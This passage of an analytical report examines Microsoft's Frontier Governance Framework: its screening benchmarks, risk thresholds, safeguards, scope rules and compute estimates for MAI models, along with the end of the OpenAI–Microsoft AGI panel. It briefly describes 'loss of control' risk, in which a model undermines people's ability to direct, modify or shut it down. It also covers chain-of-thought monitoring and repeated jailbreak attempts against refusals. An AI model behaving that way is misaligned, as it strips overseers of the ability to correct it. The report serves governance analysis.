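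No outside body had to approve Astra's release, either. US agencies examined the model beforehand under a voluntary scheme that rules out compulsory approval, and the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The expert panel would not have changed this, because none of the announced terms required a release to wait for its verdict.

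### Safeguard or distortion

Field writes that OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI, which is one reason to regret the panel's end. The October terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to make a formal claim, and independent experts would have had to examine it. They would have either given governments a credible warning that a company had built a system able to replace people in most work, or corrected an exaggerated claim. No other announced arrangement between the companies would have done either.

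But these benefits would have required the experts to have real independence from both companies, access to the model and permission to publish, none of which the companies ever promised. The public would have learned very little from a confidential verdict based on evidence that OpenAI selected.

The opposing argument is that the clause made too much money depend on whether a model was called AGI. It gave OpenAI a reason to overstate how general its models were and Microsoft a reason to dispute good evidence. This could have harmed safety as well as commerce, because developers use some of the same tests to decide how closely to study a new model for dangers. There is no evidence that either company distorted a test for this reason, but the incentive was large, and a panel with unknown members and criteria was a weak protection against it.

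Claims about AGI did not become more careful once money no longer depended on them. When Brockman welcomed the AGI era in September, it cost Microsoft nothing, so Microsoft had no contractual reason to challenge him. The technology writer Siegler found the remark "flippant" and thought that such proclamations would add to the public backlash against AI. OpenAI also had other reasons to impress people. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company had confidentially submitted the paperwork for a possible stock market listing in June.

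The amendment probably did little harm to safety. It ended a large and badly defined financial incentive, and the panel it weakened or abolished had no announced power over releases and, as far as outsiders know, no members. The main loss is an occasion for outsiders to test OpenAI's claims. A body with a different remit could provide one without any link to Microsoft's income.

Part of Amazon's investment could still depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI, according to Reuters, citing The Information. Altman has since told CNBC that OpenAI no longer makes new deals that end when AGI is achieved, because he expects AGI soon.

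## What does Microsoft's framework require before a model is released?

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the main safety rules for releasing advanced models that the company trains itself. The expert panel would have had no say over these releases. The framework covers abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Microsoft revised it in February 2026, a year after first publishing it.

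The revised text appears to be current. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), published in September, still links to it. Microsoft has also promised to publish any material revision within 30 days of adopting it, and no later version has surfaced.

Before Microsoft releases a large general-purpose model covered by its framework, it screens the model with general benchmarks. If the results are strong enough, it tests for specific dangerous abilities and rates the risk from each one. If a rating is high, Microsoft adds safeguards and tests the model again, and executives then decide whether to release it.

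### The dangers Microsoft tracks

Microsoft tracks five capabilities. Three date from 2025: giving someone significant help to build and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, giving similar help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. In 2026 Microsoft added loss of control, where a model undermines human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. It also added harmful manipulation, where a model strategically distorts people's behaviour or beliefs at scale. It has not yet set thresholds for these two.

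For each capability, Microsoft prepares a risk model with advice from outside experts. The risk model covers the most important scenarios, the people who might carry them out, and the technical bottlenecks, the steps where those people would probably get stuck without help. In a biological attack, one bottleneck might be growing enough of a pathogen. If an AI model clearly can't help with that step, Microsoft can rule out the scenario early and spend its testing time on others.

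Microsoft does not publish its risk models, so outsiders cannot check whether it chose the right scenarios. The 2026 description is still better than the 2025 one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. Microsoft's 2025 version received 18% overall, equal to the median and well below the top score, Anthropic's 34%. It received 7% for identifying risks, tied for the lowest score, because it contained little about how Microsoft looked for new dangers. The 2026 text lists several methods, including incident monitoring and open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers.

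### The leading indicator assessment

The first screening measures six general abilities that Microsoft regards as precursors to dangerous ones: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy with planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. It does not test for weapons or cyberattacks directly, but a model that cannot follow a long scientific argument, for example, is unlikely to help an expert design a new pathogen. Many of Microsoft's models are built for speed and low cost, and the screening lets the company skip the more expensive tests for them.

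One of Microsoft's three conditions for using a benchmark here is that the best models typically score below 70%, because a new model cannot score much higher than its rivals on a test they have almost mastered. Microsoft therefore has to keep replacing its benchmarks as models improve. Whether a benchmark qualifies can also depend on the testers' setup. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored above 70% on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and below it with another.

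The benchmark must also measure a general ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets. And it must have enough questions to reduce the effect of chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right, the standard error of its score is about 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.5 with 1,000, so a four-point lead on the shorter test could easily be due to chance. Microsoft does not give a minimum number of questions.

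Microsoft runs the assessment during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and again when that phase ends. It runs it again after post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems, and once more before deployment. The check after post-training is new in the 2026 text and is useful because post-training can make a model much more capable. The early checks let Microsoft pause and review a model that is improving unusually fast, though high benchmark scores alone do not require it to stop.

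After that, Microsoft repeats the screening at least every six months. A model that was harmless at release can become more capable later as people find better ways to fine-tune it or connect it to tools.

Any model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to the deeper capability assessment. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) said a model had these capabilities if it significantly exceeded the best existing performance in one of the six abilities, or exceeded it in most of them, which would mean at least four. The 2026 text uses the same term without defining it.

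The old definition compared a new model with its rivals, so a model that only equalled the best of them would not have qualified for testing, even if the best models were already dangerous. Dropping the definition may let Microsoft test such a model, or test fewer models than before. Outsiders now have no published rule to hold it to. This omission matters more than most of the others in the framework, because a model that does not qualify for testing never receives a rating for any tracked capability.

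General benchmarks could also miss a specialised danger. A model trained heavily on biology might be average at software and spatial reasoning but very helpful in a laboratory. Microsoft recognises the method's limits and intends to move toward testing directly for tracked capabilities as evaluations mature. It stated the same intention in 2025.

### The deeper capability assessment

Suppose the example model beats its rivals on four of the six abilities. Microsoft then tests whether it has any tracked capability at a high or critical level. The testers try to make the model misbehave and systematically measure its performance. They record their assumptions, method and results, along with any doubts about whether the test was valid.

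Microsoft requires testers to make a serious effort to bring out everything a model can do, because a model can fail a test if the testers don't know how to use it well. This is called "capability elicitation". Testers may fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, improve their prompts, give it tools or have several AI agents work together. Microsoft wants them to extrapolate from this effort to the resources of the people in its risk models, so that a test on a modest budget also accounts for what a well-funded group could achieve. Stelling and colleagues gave the 2025 version of the framework 75% for this part, the same as Anthropic and behind only OpenAI's 90%. Microsoft does not specify how much time or money testers should spend.

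The 2026 text gives more detail about outside testers. Internal experts who are independent of the team that built the model decide whether to involve them, and their role depends on the model's risk. Some get access to the model through an API, while others only review tests that Microsoft has already run. Those who only review tests can find mistakes in Microsoft's reasoning, but they are much less likely to discover an ability that Microsoft's own testers missed.

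In the year before its September 2026 report, Microsoft worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. But the framework does not guarantee that outsiders with direct access will test any particular model. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and Microsoft did not add such a promise in 2026.

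The deeper assessment ends with a "holistic risk assessment", which looks beyond the test scores. Microsoft considers how much help the model gives compared with existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Suppose 5% of science graduates could complete a dangerous laboratory plan with a search engine, 15% with the best downloadable model and 20% with Microsoft's new one. The new model adds 15 percentage points over the search engine, but only 5 over the downloadable model.

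Counting only the extra help makes sense because holding back a model achieves little if an equally helpful one is free to download. But the baseline rises whenever another developer releases a stronger model, so Microsoft could give a new model a lower rating than an older, less dangerous one. Stelling and colleagues similarly worry that standards could weaken across the whole industry if companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

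In the holistic assessment, Microsoft can also consider "potential system-level mitigations", such as filters in the finished product. This is awkward because Microsoft uses the results of the deeper assessment to set what it calls the pre-mitigation rating. If the assessors count a filter that is only planned, the model might receive a medium rating and skip the stage where Microsoft must test whether the filter works.

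### From medium to high

Microsoft rates the model separately for each capability that has thresholds. The thresholds are the same as in 2025.

| Rating | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyber operations | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Does not respond, or gives only public information | Helps gather public information but cannot meaningfully plan or execute an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person under an hour |
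| Medium | Gives an expert some help in developing a known threat | Partly automates preparation for low-level attacks, such as phishing, by a low-skilled person | Completes software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but needs people to correct complex errors |
| High | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert with a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person with a known one | Gives meaningful uplift to a person of low to medium skill in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Completes a range of tasks worth several days of human work and corrects complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding at expert level |
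| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful uplift with a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one | Gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables well-resourced experts to use new methods against hardened targets | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost, greatly accelerating it |

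Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium under the ordinary requirements of its Responsible AI programme. A model rated high or critical needs further review and mitigations, so the line between medium and high affects a release most.

For CBRN weapons, the risk rating depends on how much the model helps, whom it helps and whether the weapon is new. An expert has a doctorate in a related field, while a medium-skilled person might have a general science or engineering education. A model that gives an expert chemist some help with a known nerve agent is rated medium. The rating rises to high if the model gives the chemist meaningful uplift toward developing and delivering a new agent, or gives a science graduate meaningful uplift with the known one.

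The wording doesn't clearly cover a model that gives the chemist a great deal of help with the known agent. That is more than "some assistance", but for experts the high threshold covers only novel threats, so Microsoft could defend either rating.

In cyber operations, a model rated medium can help an unskilled person prepare small attacks but not carry them out. A model rated high can help people of low to medium skill create and carry out attacks that could disrupt critical infrastructure, for example by finding a chain of unknown software flaws. For autonomy, a model moves from medium to high when it can do several days of work instead of a few hours and can recover from complex errors by itself. A task that takes a person one full working day falls between the two descriptions.

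Only the threshold based on working time includes a number. The others depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which Stelling and colleagues criticise because companies rarely specify what counts as meaningful. In the laboratory example above, Microsoft could count an increase of 5 percentage points as meaningful or not.

Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as flexible enough for different models while the science of risk assessment is young. This is a reasonable argument against setting a single fixed number, since a laboratory exercise only roughly approximates a real attack and a precise cut-off could create false confidence. But a company can publish the measurements it will use and the range of results that would cause concern without claiming to be exact. Without either, two careful assessors could rate the same results differently, and a team under pressure to launch could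 easily choose the lower rating.

### Safeguards and the second test

Suppose Microsoft rates the example model medium for cyber operations and autonomy, but high for CBRN weapons because it gives science graduates meaningful uplift with a known chemical weapon. That one high rating is enough to delay the release until Microsoft has reduced the risk.

Microsoft makes security its first priority. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without Microsoft's filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Every model that undergoes the leading indicator assessment gets baseline protection. Security for a high-risk model has to withstand most cybercrime groups and insiders. Microsoft encrypts the weights, limits who can access them, uses several layers of defence in case one fails, and has testers imitate thieves. The standard for high-risk models does not mention state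 intelligence services, which might have more money and skill than a criminal group.

A critical rating calls for the strongest security, but Microsoft acknowledges that the methods need further work. These methods will probably include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte. Copying it out at one megabyte per second would take more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

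Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 49% for the security measures in the 2025 version of its framework. That was below Amazon's 74% but above the 40% that Anthropic and OpenAI each received. The 2026 text changes little. It now also refers to the security levels developed by RAND, an American research organisation, as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights, but it doesn't commit Microsoft to a particular level.

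Safety measures cover use of the model through Microsoft's own services. Microsoft can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for abuse and release it to a small group of trusted users before selling it widely. It also writes guidance for customers on the model's capabilities, limits and prohibited uses. Microsoft presents these as examples and does not specify which measures a high or a critical rating requires. It could therefore choose safeguards that suit the model, but nobody outside the company can predict what they would be.

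Microsoft then tests the model again. The framework allows release only if the model is now rated low or medium for every capability. If any rating is still high or critical, the safeguards need more work.

Refusals could lower the example model's rating for CBRN weapons from high to low while the dangerous knowledge remained in its weights, because the low threshold includes a model that does not respond to questions about developing and delivering such weapons. The quality of the second test depends on how hard testers try to get around the refusals, and Microsoft does not specify whether they must try as hard as in the first test.

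The framework also sets no maximum failure rate. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts to get weapon instructions, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and monitoring might catch the user before the hundredth, but the example shows why a low failure rate on single questions is weak evidence of safety. No company that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored above 10% for setting measurable targets of this kind.

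The rule is harder to apply to autonomy. A customer may want a model because it can work alone for several days, but this ability earns a high rating. Microsoft could lower the rating by limiting how long the model works or requiring a person to approve important steps, but it would then be rating the product with its controls rather than the model's underlying ability. The framework does not explain how Microsoft would decide whether to count these controls.

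If the second test succeeds, the staff responsible send both sets of results to the Executive Officers and recommend releasing the model. They must argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's additional benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation make the release secure. The framework has no method for weighing benefits against risk, so that comparison is a matter of judgement.

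### The promises to pause and to publish

Microsoft promises to "pause development and deployment" if the safeguards keep failing, until mitigation practices improve enough to address the risk. It made the same promise in the original framework and repeated it in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), written for an international reporting scheme run by the OECD.

The promise is stronger than one not to release a dangerous model, because it also covers development. It is also firmer than that of Elon Musk's company xAI, which wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. But Microsoft decides for itself whether it has mitigated a risk "sufficiently". It does not specify whether a pause would apply to one model or also to larger successors, or whether Microsoft would withdraw a model that customers already use. That last case could easily arise, since Microsoft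 screens models every six months to find abilities that appear after release.

Microsoft has described how it would decide whether to proceed much more clearly than what would force it to stop. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for having a defined decision procedure, level with the best companies. On commitments to halt when safeguards fall short, it was one of eight companies that scored 25% or less, while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored 50%.

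Microsoft also promises to publish information about the model's capabilities, limitations and risk classification, and about the relevant evaluations. It can leave out details that would help an attacker or reveal commercial secrets. The framework sets no deadline, so Microsoft could release the model and publish its risk classification later.

It is not entirely clear whether Microsoft has promised to publish a model's pre-mitigation or post-mitigation rating. Every released model should be rated low or medium after mitigation, so the public would learn little from that rating alone. The pre-mitigation rating would show that the example model was dangerous without its safeguards. Microsoft's guidance for customers is supposed to summarise the deeper assessment, which suggests that it should include both ratings.

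### What Microsoft changed in 2026

According to the framework's change log, the revision is a one-year update made after three sets of rules were completed: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the EU code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Apart from changes to which models the framework covers, these are the main differences.

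| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 | Reason in the change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, autonomy | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation | Part of the update after the new rules |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to a deployed model's risk profile | To match "emerging industry standards" |
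| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | To match regulatory obligations |
| Publication of revisions | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days if material | No separate reason |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | An example of a safeguard | Not mentioned | No separate reason |

The change to the deeper assessment matters most. Microsoft gives two examples of a material change: letting customers fine-tune a model, and significant fine-tuning that might affect a tracked capability. Testing after such a change makes sense because waiting for a six-month deadline could leave a newly dangerous model in use for months. Repeating an expensive test on an unchanged model may also waste experts' time.

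But a model can become more dangerous even if Microsoft does nothing. Suppose Microsoft releases a model in January, and in March outside researchers publish a technique that makes it much better at finding software flaws. Under the 2025 text, Microsoft would have had to repeat the deeper assessment by July. Under the 2026 text, it must repeat only the general screening by then, unless it notices the technique and judges that the risk has materially changed. The screening may not catch the problem, because by July the model may no longer stand out from newer ones on general benchmarks. Microsoft could have added the new trigger and kept the six-month limit. It does not name the industry standards that led it to replace the limit instead.

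The less frequent review of the framework is a smaller loss. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements every six months, but it published only one revision in the first year and has not disclosed what those discussions covered. Under a legal duty to review the framework once a year, Microsoft could still review it twice. In exchange, the public gets a firm deadline for seeing material changes, which the 2025 text did not provide.

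The deleted example concerned a model's "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. An automated monitor can read this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. In 2025 Microsoft wrote that it used such monitoring "as appropriate", so it had never promised to apply it to every model. The deletion does not show that Microsoft stopped the monitoring, but it is odd because the same revision added loss of control, a danger that such monitoring might help to detect. The only entry in the change log that might cover the deletion is a general one for "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency".

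Microsoft said in its September 2026 report that the changes to the framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". That is hard to reconcile with the new schedule for deeper assessments. Microsoft may still repeat them every six months without promising to, it may never have followed the old schedule, or it may not consider the timing of tests part of operational policy. Whichever is true, a customer or regulator reading the current framework can no longer expect a deeper assessment every six months.

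## Which models does the framework cover?

Microsoft has to screen and test only the models that fall within the framework's scope. Several of the framework's steps, such as screening a model halfway through pre-training or pausing its development, are ones that a developer is best placed to take. The text therefore gives little support to the idea that Microsoft wrote the framework to manage the release of OpenAI's models, even though most of the frontier models Microsoft sold in early 2025 came from OpenAI.

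### The 2025 rule

In February 2025, Microsoft promised to screen any model that its teams were "optimizing for frontier capabilities", any other model that it expected might have them, and any model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

The compute figure was a backstop, and Microsoft described the link between pre-training compute and performance as imperfect. It planned to revisit the figure as training became more efficient and as developers found other ways to improve models, such as giving them more computing power while they answer.

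The 2025 text is more naturally read as a plan for models that Microsoft hoped to build than as a rule for OpenAI's models. Microsoft would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to screen a new GPT model during pre-training, and OpenAI had already published its own safety framework. The best argument for the common belief that the rule covered OpenAI's models is that Microsoft wrote it while their contract still limited the size of Microsoft's own models. Two of the conditions also applied regardless of who had trained the model, so read literally, they would have covered a new GPT model that Microsoft expected to beat all others.

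### The 2026 rule

A year later Microsoft replaced all three conditions. It now screens any model "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", and gives three examples of such laws, from the European Union, California and New York.

Microsoft also screens models that it has substantially fine-tuned, including other companies' models. Fine-tuning is substantial if it takes more than a third of the computing used for the base model. If Microsoft does not know that figure for another company's model, it sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

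The appendix states twice that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". Both statements appear in passages about loss of control and harmful manipulation, but they describe the framework as a whole. The 2026 text never mentions OpenAI.

The new rule is stricter about computing because it uses the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of Microsoft's old one and counts all training rather than only pre-training. But Microsoft has dropped its promise to screen a model when staff are aiming for frontier capabilities or expect the model to have them. Staff may know that a model is unusual long before its training reaches the computing threshold.

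Microsoft said it wanted to align the framework's scope with regulations. Outsiders can check a computing total more easily than a team's intentions, but Microsoft has also tied a voluntary promise to legislators' decisions. If they raise or repeal a threshold, the framework will cover fewer models without Microsoft having to revise it or explain why.

### The laws that set the scope

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users.

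The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly about documentation and copyright.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. Microsoft signed the whole code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

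The code also helps explain why Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its tracked capabilities in 2026. Signatories must assess both, along with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Microsoft's revenue is well above that, so these duties would apply to it if it trained such a model. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and publish material changes within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. Microsoft's framework now has the same deadlines for reviewing it and publishing material changes.

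California law requires Microsoft to keep the promises in its published framework, but only for models above the threshold. Breaking a promise about a smaller model would not violate this part of the law.

New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 made it similar to California's law. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

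| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOPs (presumption) | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025; the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Required of those who sign the code | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay; the code sets deadlines by severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
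| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU has the lowest threshold, so its threshold determines the scope for most large models. But the EU rules apply only to models on the European market. If Microsoft trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and used it only for internal research, the model could fall outside the EU rules, and it would be too small for the American ones. The 2025 rule would have covered it if the team was aiming for frontier capabilities.

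### MAI-Base-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on the reasoning model of the same name, contains enough detail to estimate how much computing Microsoft used. The model is built on MAI-Base-1, which Microsoft trained from scratch on 8,192 Nvidia chips.

MAI-Base-1 is a "mixture of experts". Half of its layers contain 512 small networks, called experts, and the model uses only eight of them for each token. It has 962 billion parameters in total, but the amount of arithmetic it does depends on the 34.7 billion that are active at a time.

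Microsoft trained the model on 30 trillion tokens and then, in two further phases, on 3.4 trillion and 150 billion. That makes 33.55 trillion. With the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (33.55 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

This estimate is 30% below the EU threshold and about a fourteenth of the American one. Mistakenly using the total number of parameters would give 1.9 × 10²⁶, above both thresholds. The rule of thumb leaves out some computation, such as relating distant parts of a long text to each other, so the true figure is probably a little higher.

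Later training also counts toward the total. Microsoft turned the base model into MAI-Thinking-1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. To bring the total to 10²⁵ operations, this stage would have had to add 3 × 10²⁴, an increase of about 43%. Writing an answer takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes another six. At that rate, reaching 10²⁵ would have required about 11 trillion tokens of practice.

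Microsoft trained three specialist models this way, for scientific reasoning, coding, and helpfulness and safety, and then combined them. Its training runs lasted thousands of steps. If each specialist took 5,000 steps, reaching the EU threshold would have required about 720 million tokens per step, or 36,000 answers of 20,000 tokens each. That is possible but would be a very large amount of practice, so MAI-Thinking-1 probably stayed below the threshold.

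### MAI-Base-2

The next base model, MAI-Base-2, is much larger. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that Microsoft pre-trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active. With that many active parameters, training takes about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs per trillion tokens. Training compute would pass 10²⁵ FLOPs at about 21 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ at about 208 trillion.

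The number of tokens is unconfirmed, but there are two ways to estimate it. One is to assume that Microsoft followed its usual practice. Microsoft AI says its main training runs typically use between 500 and 1,000 tokens per active parameter.

The other way starts from the hardware. A GB200 chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Microsoft used both formats for MAI-Base-1. Le Monde Informatique reports that Microsoft increased the expert layers' use of the chips' capacity from 24% to 35%. The last two estimates in the table assume 35% for the whole run.

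| Assumption | Tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens per active parameter | 40 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 tokens per active parameter | 80 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 35% of 16-bit speed for 38 days | 96 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 35% of 8-bit speed for 38 days | 191 trillion | 9.2 × 10²⁵ |

The hardware estimates are probably too high, because long runs lose time to faults and communication between chips, and only part of the work can use 8-bit numbers. Even so, all four totals lie between the European and American thresholds. MAI-Base-2 almost certainly passed 10²⁵ during pre-training, but probably not 10²⁶.

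Ehsan reports that the model was in post-training in October, which may have added to the total. If pre-training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, post-training would have to take more than one and a half times as many for California's law to cover the model. If pre-training took 9.2 × 10²⁵, another 9% would be enough.

### How each version would treat the two models

Microsoft had already replaced the 2025 rule when it trained MAI-Base-2, but applying both rules to both models shows what the change did.

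| Model | February 2025 rule | February 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-1 | Screening required only if Microsoft was aiming for frontier capabilities or expected them | Screening probably not required |
| MAI-Base-2 | Screening probably required because of Microsoft's aim | Screening required if Microsoft offers the model in the EU |

Whether the 2025 rule covers MAI-Base-1 is debatable. Microsoft had little reason to expect it to be the best model in the world. In Microsoft's own comparison of how well base models predict unfamiliar text, DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro did better on all four tests. But Microsoft may have aimed for the frontier and missed, and outsiders cannot easily check what it intended. The 2026 rule requires Microsoft to screen the model only if later training took it past 10²⁵ operations or the Commission designates it, though Microsoft can still choose to test it.

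Microsoft's aim is clearer for MAI-Base-2, which it announced under the title "Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI" (Microsoft AI, 2026). It is less certain whether the model reached the frontier. In October, Suleyman claimed to have beaten OpenAI, comparing MAI-Base-2 with the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. In November he described the two as "in the same ballpark" (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*). MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819 on an OpenAI test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, while OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8.

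The 2025 framework defined frontier capabilities as those exceeding the best existing performance, so MAI-Base-2 probably did not have them on this evidence. Microsoft would still have had to screen it because the team was aiming for them. The 2026 rule also requires screening but bases the requirement on a number, which is an improvement for a model of this size because a number is harder to dispute.

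### Dangerous models below the thresholds

The change works less well for small models, because increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold as training becomes more efficient. Le Monde Informatique reports that, by Microsoft's measurements, MAI-Base-2 uses computing 6.3 to 12.7 times as efficiently as MAI-Base-1. If that gain holds at smaller sizes, Microsoft could use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, just below the EU presumption threshold, to train a model that would have needed 5.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOPs with its earlier methods. The measurements concern pre-training, so the gain in finished products may be smaller.

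A model can also be strong in one dangerous field without being large. In November 2026 Microsoft released seven models, including one for cybersecurity called MAI Cyber 2 Flash. On the CyberGymE2E benchmark, it beats GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, at less than 2% of the cost per task, according to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

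One benchmark does not show that the two models are equally dangerous. Microsoft sells its model for defence, and a low price per task is weak evidence of how much computing went into training. But finding flaws in order to fix them takes many of the same skills as attacking.

Suppose Microsoft made a cyber model by fine-tuning MAI-Base-1. The framework would require screening only if the fine-tuning took more than about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs or if total compute passed a legal threshold. A much smaller run on well-chosen examples might make the model very good at finding software flaws.

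The 2025 rule would not reliably have covered such a model either, because it defined frontier capabilities by general skills such as reasoning and software engineering. Neither version has a condition based on the tracked capabilities. Microsoft could close this gap by promising to screen any model it trains specifically for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, whatever its size. That would add few models to the list, all of them ones for which a computing total is least informative.

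### OpenAI and Anthropic models

Microsoft also sells models it did not train. If it fine-tunes one, the one-third rule applies. The rule closely follows the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, under which a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the compute originally used to train it generally becomes responsible for it as a developer. This is a sensible way to divide legal duties between two companies, but it was not designed to identify when fine-tuning makes a model dangerous.

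The threshold is very high in practice. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, less than 1/5,000 of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs required when the base model's training compute is unknown. A run of that size might require a new deeper assessment of a model the framework already covers, but it would not bring an OpenAI model into the framework.

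The rule can also allow more fine-tuning when Microsoft knows how much compute went into the original model. If it knows that OpenAI trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOPs, it can fine-tune that model with up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs before the framework applies, which may be as much compute as it used to pre-train MAI-Base-2. The limit is a tenth of that if Microsoft doesn't know OpenAI's figure.

Microsoft probably knows how much computing at least some OpenAI models use. Suleyman could hardly have compared the two companies' computing without knowing this, and he said his comparisons drew on technical information Microsoft held about OpenAI's models, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider's account.

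A model from another company that Microsoft deploys unchanged appears to fall outside the framework. The phrase "any model that is in scope" of frontier laws could include an OpenAI model, since those laws apply to OpenAI too. But if the framework already covered every large model from another company, Microsoft would have little need for a separate rule for the ones it fine-tunes heavily. The appendix's reference to first-party development also suggests that unchanged models are excluded.

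Such a model still has some oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own safety framework and duties under the frontier laws. Microsoft also applies its broader AI governance programme to every model and system it develops or deploys, with evaluations and safeguards suited to the product. The programme is based on the company's Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft has since rewritten to manage risk across the life of a system. But the framework's specific promises do not cover these models, so Microsoft has not promised to rate an unchanged OpenAI model for CBRN weapons, or to hold it back until every rating is medium or lower.

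This division is defensible because the developer knows how it trained the model and can change the weights if a test goes badly. A second full assessment would be expensive and might only repeat the first. The frontier laws also place the main duties on the developer, so making Microsoft responsible as well could leave each company relying on the other.

However, Microsoft can change how dangerous a model is without altering its weights. It can connect the model to a customer's files and tools, or run it with different filters from those the developer tested. OpenAI's test results would then be poor evidence of how safe Microsoft's product is. The companies' standards may also differ. Under the framework, Microsoft could not release a model of its own that was still rated critical for cyber operations after safeguards. If OpenAI released such a model under its own rules, the framework would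 not stop Microsoft from selling it.

The Deployment Safety Board may no longer meet, and its remit did not include Anthropic's models. Microsoft could fill the gap without repeating all of the developer's tests. It could review the developer's results, test its own filters and tools against the tracked capabilities, and publish a rating for the model as its customers will use it.

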